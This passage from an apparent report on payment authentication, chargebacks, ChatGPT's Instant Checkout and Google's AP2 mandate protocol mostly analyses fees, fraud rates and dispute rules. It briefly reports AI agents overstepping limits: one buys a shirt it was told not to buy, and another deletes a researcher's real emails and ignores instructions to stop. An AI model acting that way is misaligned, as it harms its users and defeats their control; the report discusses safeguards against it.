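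Fixed rules also weaken in practice. Europe's supervisors delayed enforcing SCA for more than a year, and firms still report a quarter of unchecked remote card payments under a catch-all category that regulators distrust. But the EBA and ECB could spot that category because the law required firms to give a reason for each skipped check. Under a rule that requires only good results, the same payments might count as a matter of the firm's judgement. If Britain wants to notice such weakening early, the FCA will need to keep collecting fraud rates for each reason firms give for skipping checks, and publish them.

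France is moving the other way. Its observatory has steadily lowered the limit on how much one merchant can charge to a card in 24 hours through online payments that bypass 3-D Secure without a valid reason. Since January 2026 the limit has been one cent for merchants whose acquirer is in the EEA, so French issuers are supposed to refuse practically all such payments. In March 2026 the observatory extended the policy to acquirers in Britain and Switzerland, with a limit of €1.01. A British shop that stops using 3-D Secure may therefore lose its French customers, even if the FCA allows the change.

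The FCA will also have to decide which outcomes count, because fraud rates leave out mistaken purchases. The FCA's Consumer Duty could cover some of these, since it requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. But a supervisor can quickly compare two banks' fraud rates, and would find it much harder to show that one bank's customers regret more of their purchases.

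## Chargebacks and who pays for a disputed purchase

Card disputes cover unwanted purchases as well as theft, unlike Europe's fraud rates. When a buyer disputes a charge, the card network can reverse the payment through a chargeback. The networks write the chargeback rules, which apply alongside any refund rights the law provides. These rules determine which firm bears the loss, so they affect which checks a merchant finds worth keeping.

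### From complaint to ruling

Suppose the buyer of the $100 shoes sees the charge on a card statement and disputes it in the bank's app. The issuer asks what went wrong and chooses a reason code, the network's number for that type of complaint. According to ChargebackStop's *Visa Chargeback Guide*, the code determines what evidence the merchant needs, and Visa sorts its codes into four categories: fraud, authorisation errors (such as charging a card that the issuer had declined), processing errors (such as charging twice) and consumer disputes (such as goods that never arrived or didn't match their description).

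The issuer often gives the buyer a temporary refund, called a provisional credit, while it investigates. The network takes the $100 back from the acquirer, which takes it from the merchant and usually adds a fee. By then the merchant has lost both the shoes and the money and hasn't had a chance to respond.

The merchant can accept the loss or send evidence, such as a delivery record or messages from the buyer. The issuer, which is the buyer's bank, reviews the evidence first. If the two sides still disagree, either can eventually ask the card network to rule, and the loser pays fees that can reach several hundred dollars. Few merchants would risk those fees over a small purchase, so the issuer effectively decides most small disputes.

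For fraud claims, Visa's system first assigns the loss using data about the payment, such as whether the issuer authenticated the buyer. The merchant can present evidence only later and, as ChargebackStop notes, under less favourable conditions.

### Stolen cards, wrong goods and first-party misuse

Disputes that look alike on a bank's form can have very different causes.

| What happened | What the buyer tells the bank | Evidence that helps the merchant |
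|---|---|---|
| A thief used the card | "I did not authorise this" | Proof that the issuer authenticated the payment |
| The shop sent the wrong shoes | "This is not what I ordered" | The order page, photographs, messages |
| The buyer ordered the shoes, then disputed the charge (first-party misuse) | Often "I did not authorise this" | Earlier orders from the same device that nobody disputed |

First-party misuse includes both lies and honest mistakes, and the merchant sees the same claim either way. A buyer may dispute a purchase by mistake because they don't recognise the company name on a statement or don't know that their partner used the card.

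For such claims, Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 programme compares the disputed payment with the customer's earlier purchases to show that the cardholder probably took part. Visa says that since October 2025 it has automatically identified qualifying US payments when the merchant sends data through Visa's 3-D Secure service, even if the buyer saw no prompt (Visa, 2026). This helps to show who paid, but not whether the buyer wanted the shoes.

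### Why US merchants left 3-D Secure off

As in Europe, authenticating a buyer through 3-D Secure normally shifts liability for fraud from a US merchant to the issuer. US shops could therefore have passed much of their fraud loss to the banks by turning the check on, but many left it off. Mastercard's fraud programme reflects the difference in use between countries. According to PayPal's *Excessive Fraud Merchant Program*, one condition for penalties is using 3-D Secure for less than 10% of payments in countries like the United States, or less than 50% in countries that require authentication.

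Lost sales explain much of this. In Ravelin's figures, only 61% of North American 3-D Secure attempts succeeded in the first seven months of 2024. If a quarter of the failures were honest buyers who gave up, the check would lose the shop roughly 10% of all buyers. On the $100 shoes, with an $18 margin, that would cost the shop an average of $1.80 per order. If 0.2% of orders are fraudulent, skipping the check would cost only 20 cents per order. The shop would benefit from checking an order only if its fraud risk were above 1.8%.

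A shop therefore has reason to screen its orders and send only the suspicious ones through 3-D Secure. But that shifts losses on its riskiest orders to issuers and gives the shop less reason to refuse those orders. TabaPay's *New Pilot Program Impacting Liability Shift for Mastercard 3-D Secure Transactions* describes a response that Mastercard began testing in February 2026. On some US cards, Mastercard now scores the risk of payments to merchants that aren't on its approved list. Unless the risk score is low, the issuer receives the payment data but doesn't challenge the buyer, and the merchant remains liable for fraud even though it requested authentication.

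Merchants have more reason to use the check as it gets easier to pass. Under the same assumptions, the 85% success rate that Ravelin reported for 2025 would make it worthwhile for orders with a fraud risk above about 0.7%. European merchants had to use it even when their own calculations favored skipping it. The comparison suggests that relieving merchants of fraud losses isn't enough to make them add a step that loses many sales.

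The networks now also charge for skipping authentication. PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release* (2026) lists a Mastercard fee on most exemptions from strong customer authentication in the EU and Britain. In October 2026 the fee changed from a flat two cents to 5 basis points on domestic payments, or five cents on a €100 order. In January 2027, Mastercard will introduce a 5-basis-point fee on unauthenticated payments in Britain, where the government plans to remove the authentication requirement from legislation. But the shop in the earlier European example lost 54 cents of profit per €100 order by keeping the check, so a five-cent fee wouldn't change its decision to skip it.

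### What the chargeback figures count

Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback for businesses?* (2025, updated June 2026) forecasts 359 million chargebacks worldwide in 2029, based on research with the consultancy Datos Insights. That would be 37% more than in 2025, which implies about 262 million that year. Visa said it processed 106 million disputes, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). Neither total measures how many purchases went wrong, because buyers and merchants settle many problems without a dispute.

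Mastercard estimates that a chargeback costs a merchant $128 on average, including outside fees and the merchant's own staff and systems. US financial institutions spend about $9 to $10 on each dispute. Chargebacks are forecast to total $46.1 billion in 2029, which also works out to about $128 each, so handling a typical dispute costs a merchant roughly as much as the disputed purchase.

The Merchant Risk Council and Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) gives a lower average of just over $80. The Merchant Risk Council is a trade association for online sellers, and the survey covered more than 1,200 merchants in 37 countries, according to Visa Acceptance Solutions' *MRC Vegas 2026* (2026). At an $18 margin, one dispute uses up the profit on between four and seven ordinary sales, depending on the estimate.

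Merchant win rates are less informative because merchants choose which disputes to fight. A shop that contests 40% of its disputes and wins half of those has a 50% win rate but wins only 20% of all its disputes. According to Tearsheet, issuers and merchants often write off small amounts instead of pursuing them. Published win rates come mainly from merchant surveys and firms that sell help with disputes.

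The most repeated figure on first-party misuse seems to rest on a misreading. Mastercard's *2025 State of Chargebacks* (2025), based on research with issuers and merchants in Australia, Brazil, Britain and the United States, attributed 45% of chargebacks to fraud. According to Tearsheet, this covered both fraud by genuine customers (first-party) and fraud by thieves (third-party). TechRadar's *Businesses globally set to lose USD15 billion in 2025* (2025) attributed the whole 45% to customers falsely denying their purchases. The $15 billion in its headline is about 45% of the $33.79 billion in chargebacks forecast for that year, so it probably includes theft too.

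The trend is also uncertain. *The evolution of first-party misuse* (Witten, 2025) cites the Merchant Risk Council's 2025 survey as showing significant declines, but *E-commerce payments enter the age of managed complexity*, from Payments Industry Intelligence, reports that 64% of merchants saw an increase in the 2026 survey. Witten writes for Verifi, a Visa business that sells dispute tools, and defines misuse as consumers disputing a legitimate purchase. A merchant that decides whether a purchase was legitimate is judging a complaint against itself, as Google was with children's in-app purchases.

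Fraud chargeback losses on the payment processor Adyen's platform fell 20% in 2025, while the average disputed amount fell 23%, according to Chain Store Age's *Adyen fraudulent chargeback scale grows*. If the two figures cover the same disputes, the number of disputes rose by about 4% even though losses fell.

None of these sources counts buyers who keep a wrong purchase without complaining. Surveys that asked buyers about every order, not just the disputed ones, would give a better estimate. Such surveys seem especially important for agent purchases, where mistakes may be harder to spot.

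### The networks' own limits

Visa and Mastercard also penalise merchants with too many disputes. In June 2025, Visa introduced a single ratio for online and other remote payments in its Acquirer Monitoring Program. Its fact sheet (Visa, 2025) gives the formula:

Visa's ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled transactions

All three are monthly counts, so a wrong $20 shirt matters as much as a stolen $2,000 laptop. The ratio is broader than Europe's fraud rate because disputes include complaints about goods as well as fraud claims. The formula in Checkout.com's *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)* counts an order twice if the issuer reports it as fraud and the buyer also disputes it, though PayPal describes the fraud reports as covering only undisputed fraud.

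| Programme | Level that triggers it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Visa, merchant | 1.5%, with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month | $8 for each one |
| Visa, acquirer | 0.5% across its merchants; higher level at 0.7% | $4 for each one; $8 at the higher level |
| Mastercard, chargebacks | 1.5% and 100 chargebacks; higher level at 3% and 300 | Fines that depend on the number of months |
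| Mastercard, fraud | 0.5%, with $50,000 in fraud chargebacks, 1,000 sales and little use of 3-D Secure | $500 in the second month, rising to $100,000 from the nineteenth |

Visa's merchant limit applies in the United States, Canada, the EU and Asia-Pacific. In April 2026, Visa lowered it from 2.2%. TabaPay's *Network Monitoring Programs* is the source for the Mastercard chargeback levels. According to PayPal's *Spring 2026 Release Guide* (2026), when an acquirer breaches its limit, its merchants whose own ratio is 0.5% or more also face fines.

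Mastercard can fine a merchant under its fraud programme only if the merchant meets all of the programme's criteria. One criterion for US merchants is that less than 10% of their payments go through 3-D Secure, so a merchant with too much fraud can avoid the programme by sending at least 10% through it. This gives high-fraud merchants a reason to restore a check that US law doesn't require.

In April 2027, Mastercard will replace its monitoring of acquirers with a system that also covers merchants and monitors fraud and chargebacks together, according to Checkout.com's *Mastercard Global Merchant Audit Program (GMAP)* (2026). A merchant that stays in the worst category for more than two months will be liable for all fraud chargebacks on its sales from the three months before Mastercard identified it and the six months after. Justt's *Mastercard GMAP* reports that the 1.5% chargeback threshold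 will gradually fall to 0.9% by 2031. Justt sells dispute management, so it benefits when merchants worry about these limits.

### One shop near Visa's threshold

This example again uses the shop that was deciding whether to drop a confirmation screen, but its 100,000 checkouts are now per month. Dropping the screen would bring in $54,000 in margin from extra sales. If buyers dispute a third of wrong orders, each wrong order costs the shop $13 on average. The example also assumes that everyone pays by Visa and that the shop already has 500 other disputes and fraud reports a month.

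| Wrong orders without the screen | Visa's ratio | Gain before Visa's fee | Gain after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.57% | $51,400 | $51,400 |
| 2% | 1.17% | $28,000 | $28,000 |
| 3% | 1.50% | $15,000 | $3,000 |
| 3.6% | 1.70% | $7,200 | −$6,400 |

If 3% of orders are wrong, buyers dispute 1,000 of the 3,000 wrong orders. The other 500 disputes bring the shop to exactly 1,500 disputes and a 1.5% dispute rate, and it pays $8 for each dispute, or $12,000. With the fee, removing the confirmation screen stops being profitable at about 3.2% wrong orders instead of 4.15%. The network can therefore discourage the shop from removing the screen without requiring confirmation.

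That limit is still far too loose to protect buyers, because once their losses are counted, dropping the confirmation screen does more harm than good above 0.68%. The acquirer's threat to stop serving the shop is stronger. The acquirer's own limit is an average of 0.5% across the shops it serves, and a shop at 1.17% is at more than twice that. If the shop earns $1.8 million in margin a month, a 2% chance of losing card payments for a month costs it $36,000 on average, more than the $28,000 it gains from dropping the screen.

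Shops can also avoid the fee by settling disputes early through tools such as Rapid Dispute Resolution, because Visa leaves those disputes out of its count. If the shop's count were exactly 1,500, settling one more dispute this way would save it the whole $12,000 fee. The buyer who complained would get a refund, but the 2,000 who said nothing would still have the wrong goods. The minimum of 1,500 also protects small shops. A shop with 20,000 orders a month would reach it only if disputes and fraud reports amounted to 7.5% of its orders.

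Visa loosened these limits after feedback from merchants and processors, raising the monthly minimum from 1,000 to 1,500 and delaying the lower merchant threshold by three months, according to Checkout.com. Although a network can tighten its rules faster than a legislature can, complaints from its customers can also lead it to relax them.

### An order that nobody asked for

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel describes a person who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. When the person disputes the charge, the retailer has a record of an order from the customer's account, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records can be accurate without settling the dispute, because nothing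 connects the charge to that instruction.

The fault may lie in an older permission. Weeks earlier, the person might have given the agent an access token, which lets software use an account without the password. The token still works at the checkout, and the ban on buying this shirt is recorded only in the provider's system, so the retailer cannot know to refuse the order.

The dispute over the shirt doesn't fit the usual reason codes well. It isn't a typical fraud claim, because the agent had real access to the account, and the retailer may have sent exactly the shirt on its product page. If the bank treats the complaint as fraud anyway, the retailer could point to the account's history of undisputed orders, and an honest buyer's claim would look like first-party misuse. The only record that supports the buyer belongs to the agent's provider, which isn't usually a party to a chargeback and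 may not want to prove its own agent's mistake.

A connected set of records would help with the shirt, because the instruction was clear. It would help less with an example in Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), in which an agent books a flight that meets every condition the traveller set but allows only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags during a connection. The records would show that the agent followed its instructions, but the ticket would still be useless. A person who looked at the itinerary before paying might have spotted the problem.

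Luitel notes that a US Senate bill from July 2026 would generally require such agents to keep records of their actions, but wouldn't expressly require records that connect the different companies. Signed mandates could provide part of that connection.

### What the networks have decided about agents

Visa's published rules go furthest. Its framework dates from 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Goodwin says a provider of agent payments must register with Visa, verify the buyer's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. According to TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, the rules also make the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". This could make it harder for the shirt buyer to claim fraud, though Visa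 also requires controls that should have stopped the purchase.

The rules require providers to keep order confirmations for 120 days. That may be too short for travel, because a buyer might not discover a problem until the day of a flight booked six months earlier. An order confirmation also doesn't show why the agent chose that flight. TinyFish, a software company, found no reason code for agent purchases in either Visa's or Mastercard's public guides, so banks have to fit these complaints into existing categories.

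When FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* compared the two networks, Mastercard's public processing rules didn't mention agents. Mastercard instead sets conditions through products such as Agent Pay. The law firm also explains why ordinary 3-D Secure can fail when an agent pays. The issuer detects a computer in a data centre and no sign of a person typing, so it asks for proof that someone is there. An agent without access to the buyer's phone can't provide a fingerprint or a texted code.

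The networks are solving this part by authenticating buyers when they instruct the agent. Visa's European launch in July 2026 used passkeys, which let a buyer approve with a fingerprint or face, and involved more than 30 issuers and four merchants. Suresh, who leads agentic commerce at the payment processor Worldpay, writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that the issuer generally bears the loss from fraud if the agent authenticates properly and pays with a correctly issued token. Suresh adds that there is no liability shift specifically for agents, and no clear rule for an agent that misunderstands its instructions. American Express has promised to protect cardholders when a registered agent makes a purchase, but Suresh notes that this doesn't settle what the merchant pays.

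The merchant will often pay when a bank accepts a complaint about an agent's choice. Goodwin points out that large merchants can use contracts to pass this risk to the agent's provider, but smaller ones usually lack the bargaining power. Suresh also expects some buyers to blame an agent for a purchase they regret. Merchants have good reason to object to paying for either kind of complaint, because they may have had no part in designing the agent or deciding when it asks for approval.

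A panel at a November 2026 banking conference discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated to an agent, since they may see only what the agent spent (PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). Goodwin recommends a confirmation step for unusual merchants or amounts. It acknowledges that asking buyers to review the terms before every purchase would reduce risk but make the product less attractive.

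Visa's present dispute ratio counts a dispute against the merchant, even when the agent's provider removed the confirmation. Since providers must register, Visa could apply the same method to them, calculating a ratio for each one and charging those whose agents cause too many complaints. Suresh proposes a similar measure for merchants, a score for each agent based on its returns and chargebacks. Either measure would affect the provider that removed the confirmation.

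These limits apply only when the agent pays by card. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a system that lets agents pay websites directly in stablecoins (digital tokens whose value usually follows the dollar). x402 has no chargebacks, so a buyer would have to persuade the seller or provider to return the money.

There are still no public dispute rates for agent purchases. The closest figure comes from *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce*, by Sadanani, who works on agent payments at Stripe. Sadanani writes that fraud rates have been "near zero" since Stripe launched its service with retailers such as Coach and Ashley Furniture, but gives no number of orders and no rate for disputes or returns. The low fraud rate is encouraging, but Sadanani describes the system's ordinary checkout as including a human confirmation step, so the rate comes from purchases that a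 person approved. It also doesn't count purchases that buyers later regretted.

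## ChatGPT's Instant Checkout

Stripe also helped build Instant Checkout, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in September 2025 so that people could buy products without leaving the chat. Buyers no longer had to visit the shop's website, but they still had to confirm the purchase. OpenAI withdrew the feature about six months later, after few merchants had joined and sales were disappointing. Merchants went back to their own checkouts, which usually have more steps.

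### From question to order

When someone asked for running shoes under $100, for example, ChatGPT listed products from across the web, some with a "Buy" button. A shopper who tapped it had to confirm the order, shipping and payment details in the chat. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) promised that users would "explicitly confirm each step before any action is taken". An order could contain only one item. At launch, US users could buy from US sellers on Etsy. OpenAI said more than a million Shopify shops would follow.

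Search Engine Land's *Instant Checkout in ChatGPT brings agentic commerce to life* describes how ChatGPT and the merchant processed an order. ChatGPT sent the merchant the shopper's request, the merchant replied with delivery options, and ChatGPT sent back the shopper's choice. The merchant could then accept or decline the order. It charged the buyer through its own payment provider, using a token that worked only for that amount and that merchant. The merchant was the merchant of record, the business that legally makes the sale, so it handled delivery and returns.

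ChatGPT therefore did much less than an agent that shops on its own. The shopper picked the shoes, saw the price and pressed the button, much as Amazon's one-click customers did.

The merchant paid OpenAI a fee, which OpenAI called small. *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) put it at 4% and reported that merchants found it too expensive. On the $100 shoes with an $18 margin, the fee would take $4, so a shop would need 29% more sales to earn the same profit as on its own site. OpenAI told merchants that the feature "makes conversion faster and more likely", according to eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT*. OpenAI refunded the fee if the buyer returned the product, which gave it some reason to avoid wrong orders, but it still earned $4 when a buyer ended up keeping shoes they didn't want.

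Merchants who didn't enable Instant Checkout also risked a lower ranking. OpenAI said that products with the feature got no preference in ChatGPT's results, but when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they had enabled it.

### Few shops and few sales

On 3 March 2026, Shopify's president told investors that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. *OpenAI Pulls Back on ChatGPT Instant Checkout*, a post on the trade blog EcomCrew, attributes all 12 to ChatGPT, but the president's figure also covered other companies' tools, so fewer may have been using Instant Checkout.

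It is hard to tell how many of the other merchants refused. Built In's *OpenAI Equips ChatGPT With Online Shopping Capabilities* reported at launch that Shopify would let merchants choose between Instant Checkout and their own stores. But Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* lists signing up merchants among the project's problems, so some may have been waiting to be added.

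Big sellers that joined were disappointed too. Etsy offered millions of items but told Modern Retail that it hadn't seen a large volume of sales (*What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout*, 2026). Walmart offered about 200,000 products from November 2025 (Search Engine Land, *Walmart*). Daniel Danker, who runs Walmart's AI work, told Wired that products sold inside ChatGPT had a third of the conversion rate of those that required a click through to Walmart's site.

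Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* dates the feature's removal to 4 March. That day Danker called it "a very temporary moment in time" at an investor conference, Retail Insight Network reported. Three weeks later, OpenAI said in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version hadn't been flexible enough, so it would let merchants use their own checkouts and focus on helping people find products. Its documentation still listed Instant Checkout for approved partners, according to TechInformed.

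Shopify's merchants now take payment in their own online stores, which open in a browser inside the ChatGPT app or in a separate tab. Walmart built an app within ChatGPT where customers can link their Walmart accounts and use Walmart's loyalty scheme and payment system. Most merchants with such apps still send buyers to their own websites to pay, according to Forrester.

### Walmart's threefold gap

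Walmart's figure means that if 3% of the shoppers who clicked through to Walmart bought something, about 1% of those shopping in the chat did. But Danker was comparing two different selections of products, and some goods sell more easily than others whatever the checkout looks like. The figure therefore doesn't prove that people won't buy inside a chatbot, though commentators often cite it as proof.

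The shoppers probably differed as well. Someone who leaves a conversation to open Walmart's website has already shown some intention to buy. On another occasion, Danker said that vitamin and protein supplements were the two products people bought most from Walmart on ChatGPT (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). Danker guessed that many of these purchases began with a health question, such as what to know when starting a weight-loss drug. People asking that may be less ready to buy than people looking for a particular television.

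Even for the same shopper and product, the two routes differed in several ways. Walmart's site had the customer's basket and account, while Instant Checkout had a new screen and a limit of one item. A fairer test would show the same product to similar shoppers and randomly give half of them a "Buy" button and the other half a link. That would measure the combined effect of all the differences. To measure the effect of the missing basket alone, OpenAI would have had to add a basket and change nothing else.

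Walmart also had a reason to publicise the result, because it was promoting its own shopping assistant, Sparky. But a threefold gap is large, and Etsy's sales were also weak, so Instant Checkout probably sold less than an ordinary link would have, though nobody has shown how much less.

### Baskets, points and trust

Danker blamed the lack of a multi-item cart. Customers feared that buying items one at a time would bring them five boxes when they wanted one, and many already had other goods in their Walmart carts. This is convincing for a supermarket but explains less about Etsy, where a shopper may well want only one item, such as a vase.

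Missing discounts and stock data may also have mattered. In October 2025 an executive at a large specialty retailer told Modern Retail that Instant Checkout would need real-time stock levels, coupons, loyalty accounts and store pick-up before it was ready. Instant Checkout never got these features, according to Modern Retail. Shoppers who give up a coupon or loyalty points to buy in the chat pay more for the same item, and saving a few taps may not be worth that.

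The evidence on trust is weaker. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* describes a March 2026 survey in which regular users of AI answer services said they used them least for completing purchases. But the survey covered Britain and Canada as well as the United States, and OpenAI had launched Instant Checkout only for US users, who could use it at only a few shops. The low use may therefore partly reflect a lack of access. An Expedia executive told Modern Retail that travellers prefer to book with a brand they trust, which may be true, but Expedia has a commercial interest in saying so.

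Instant Checkout asked shoppers to confirm every purchase, so their distrust can't have come from an agent buying things without asking. The failure of Instant Checkout is therefore poor evidence about purchases without confirmation.

EcomCrew adds that OpenAI never built a system to collect and remit state sales taxes, and takes this as a sign that sales stayed low. If so, the missing system was more a result of the failure than a cause.

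The merchants' motives are clearer because they have described them. Marshal Cohen of the research firm Circana said that a retailer wants to show customers its other products and would become a "commodity-based business" if someone else controlled its customers. Etsy expects its own ChatGPT app to give it more control over what shoppers see. These motives help explain why merchants abandoned Instant Checkout, but not why shoppers who were offered a "Buy" button so rarely used it. The missing baskets and discounts are the best explanation so far for the shoppers' behavior.

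### The steps that merchants defend

Merchants don't always want fewer steps. Many chose a longer checkout over ChatGPT's Instant Checkout because the extra pages were their own and earned them money. They had less reason to accept authentication steps. European retailers complained that the prompts reduced their sales, and American shops left 3-D Secure off for much the same reason.

The earlier arithmetic for a confirmation screen left out this income. In that example, the screen cost the shop $54,000 in margin and left it with 97,000 buyers. If the shop also used the screen to suggest socks and shoe polish, and 5% of those buyers added something with a margin of $12, the suggestions would bring in $58,200. The shop should then keep the screen even if it never prevents a wrong order. Customer data and loyalty sign-ups would add to the screen's value.

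Merchants oppose banks' authentication prompts because the prompts don't generate sales. A confirmation in an agent's wallet doesn't generate sales either, so merchants have little reason to defend it unless they pay for the mistakes it prevents. They are much more likely to keep a confirmation on their own order page.

Buyers get some benefits from a merchant's own checkout page. Instacart, the grocery delivery company, told Modern Retail that checking out on its own site lets it account for current stock, substitutions and dietary preferences. But a page designed to sell more can be a worse confirmation, as the FTC's case over Amazon Prime suggests. A merchant that keeps the page to make money may add so many offers that the buyer can hardly find the total.

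Agents threaten that income because they may ignore the socks when sent to buy running shoes. This may be one reason some companies refuse agents altogether, though security and fraud are plausible reasons too. United Airlines said in November 2026 that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its platform (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). Amazon had announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI that February, so it evidently treats owning part of an agent's maker as separate from letting other companies' agents buy from its shop.

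### OpenAI's second attempt

OpenAI returned to payments with Visa's help. In June 2026 the two companies announced that Visa's payment tools would work inside ChatGPT and that users could set spending caps, merchant limits and approval requirements, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). On 13 November OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It initially works with dots, OpenAI's personal agents.

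| | Instant Checkout (2025) | ChatGPT Wallet (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Users at launch | Free, Plus and Pro users in the US | Adult Pro subscribers in the US |
| Checkout | In the chat | The shop's existing checkout |
| Buyer's approval | Order, shipping and payment details | Items, total and card, plus a check such as a face or fingerprint scan |
| OpenAI's fee | 4% | None for now |

The new product requires more of the buyer than the old one did. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents the security check on every purchase as a selling point. After the buyer approves, the agent pays with a substitute card number, as with Link. OpenAI also keeps a record of what the buyer approved.

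Merchants get their own checkout back and pay no fee, which resolves two of their complaints about Instant Checkout. They may still lose the chance to sell extras, since the agent browses the shop's pages instead of the customer. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, writes that shops which built defences against automated checkout now have to tell wanted bots from unwanted ones. Until they can, their fraud filters may decline orders that the buyer has already approved with a fingerprint.

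Google has stayed closer to OpenAI's original idea. On the day OpenAI explained its retreat, Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reported that Gap sells its clothes directly within Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Walmart also agreed in January to sell through Gemini, at first without fresh or frozen food (Fortune, 2026). By March it planned to put Sparky in Gemini too, as it had in ChatGPT.

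Companies have published little about how many people use these services. Instacart says that AI agents produce a very small percentage of its orders. PYMNTS's *Walmart’s Secret Weapon Is the Boring Old Store* reports that Sparky's weekly users more than doubled in one quarter, but that is a count of people who talk to the assistant, not of purchases. When OpenAI announced the wallet, it gave no sales target and said only that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

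ChatGPT Wallet and Meta's Muse ask before every purchase, while Stripe's Link also lets people approve a budget in advance. OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over to their agents too, within limits on spending, categories or time. Visa's Jack Forestell told Ortutay and Sweet to imagine approving an agent's purchases a thousand times, until the agent asks, "Do you want me to just not check?" A thousand good orders would be a decent reason to say yes, provided the buyer had read the approval requests and not just tapped through them.

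## Permission given in advance, and tests of whether agents stay within it

Someone who lets an agent buy without asking first still has to tell it what it may buy. The shop and the bank don't see those instructions, so they need a record they can check. The payments industry calls this record a mandate, and the most detailed public design for one is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. A mandate can stop an agent from overspending, but it does much less to stop it from buying the wrong thing within budget.

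Google's launch examples included an agent that buys concert tickets unattended, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. But under the AP2 roadmap, the first version focused on purchases made with the buyer present. Google added payments made while the buyer is absent in version 0.2, released in April 2026. At the same time, it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards.

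### Who checks a purchase

Telling an agent to ask first isn't a dependable safeguard. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and didn't stop when told to. AP2 therefore relies on ordinary software outside the agent to check each purchase.

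AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes five roles: the shopping agent, the merchant, the merchant's payment processor, the credential provider and the trusted surface. The credential provider, such as a wallet, supplies the card details or a token. The trusted surface is the screen where the buyer gives consent. It must not run on a language model, which should keep an agent from answering the consent request itself.

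However, one company can fill several or all of these five roles. In one variant of the design, the key that signs the buyer's approval belongs to the agent's provider rather than the buyer. The merchant then has only the provider's word that the buyer approved, which would be weak evidence in a dispute about that provider's agent.

The trusted surface signs two documents. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the wallet, the processor and sometimes the card network. Each document has a closed form, which approves one finished order, and an open form, which sets limits for a future order.

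### Two concert tickets with the buyer present

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a person who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Suppose the tickets are already on sale and the agent finds a pair for $880.

The agent puts the tickets in a cart, and the ticket seller returns a signed order listing the seats and the price. The agent drafts the two mandates and passes them to the trusted surface, which shows the buyer the order and the card. The buyer approves, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both mandates, which each contain a hash of the seller's order (a short code computed from the order's contents). If the seats or the price change afterwards, the order will no longer match the hash.

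Next, the agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet, which checks it and returns a payment token. The agent gives the token and the Checkout Mandate to the seller. The seller compares the mandate with the current cart, and its processor checks that the payment belongs to the same order. The seller and the processor then issue signed receipts.

This confirmation is stronger than the dynamic linking Europe requires for online payments, because AP2's hash covers the goods as well as the amount and the payee. A buyer could still approve the purchase without noticing that the seats are behind a pillar, but the seller couldn't swap the seats later.

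### The same tickets with the buyer away

Suppose the tickets go on sale while the buyer is on a plane. Before leaving, the buyer describes what they want. The agent has to repeat back what it thinks it should buy, and it drafts open mandates with the limits. The buyer approves these limits on the trusted surface, again with a fingerprint or similar check. The open mandates also name the agent's cryptographic key, so no other program can use them. AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows.

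When the sale opens, the agent fills a cart and gets a signed order from the seller, as before. This time the agent signs the closed mandates itself and sends them with the open ones the buyer approved. The wallet checks that $880 is under the limit and that the payee and card are allowed. The seller checks that the tickets are among those the buyer accepted. If either check fails, the purchase stops.

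The agent may not present its open mandates again unless it receives a rejection. This rule is meant to keep it from buying a second pair elsewhere, but it works only if the agent obeys it, and AP2 otherwise treats the agent as a possible attacker. A careful wallet would therefore also refuse the second payment.

Approval of the finished order is therefore optional, but the seller or the wallet can still require it. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, either can return an error that brings the buyer back to approve the order in person. AP2's documentation suggests that a seller might do this when the request doesn't name a specific product. But a seller with two tickets to sell has little reason to risk the sale by asking for approval, unless it expects to pay for a wrong order.

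### What the limits can express

AP2's *Payment Mandate* and AP2's *Checkout Mandate* define the standard limits.

| Limit | In the ticket example | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per payment | $1,000 at most | Wallet, and the network if involved |
| Payee and card | The ticket seller, one named card | Wallet, and the network if involved |
| Payment dates | The day of the sale | Wallet, and the network if involved |
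| Total budget and frequency, for repeat purchases | Not needed | Wallet, and the network if involved |
| Allowed merchants | The ticket seller | Merchant |
| Acceptable items and quantity | Two tickets from a list | Merchant |

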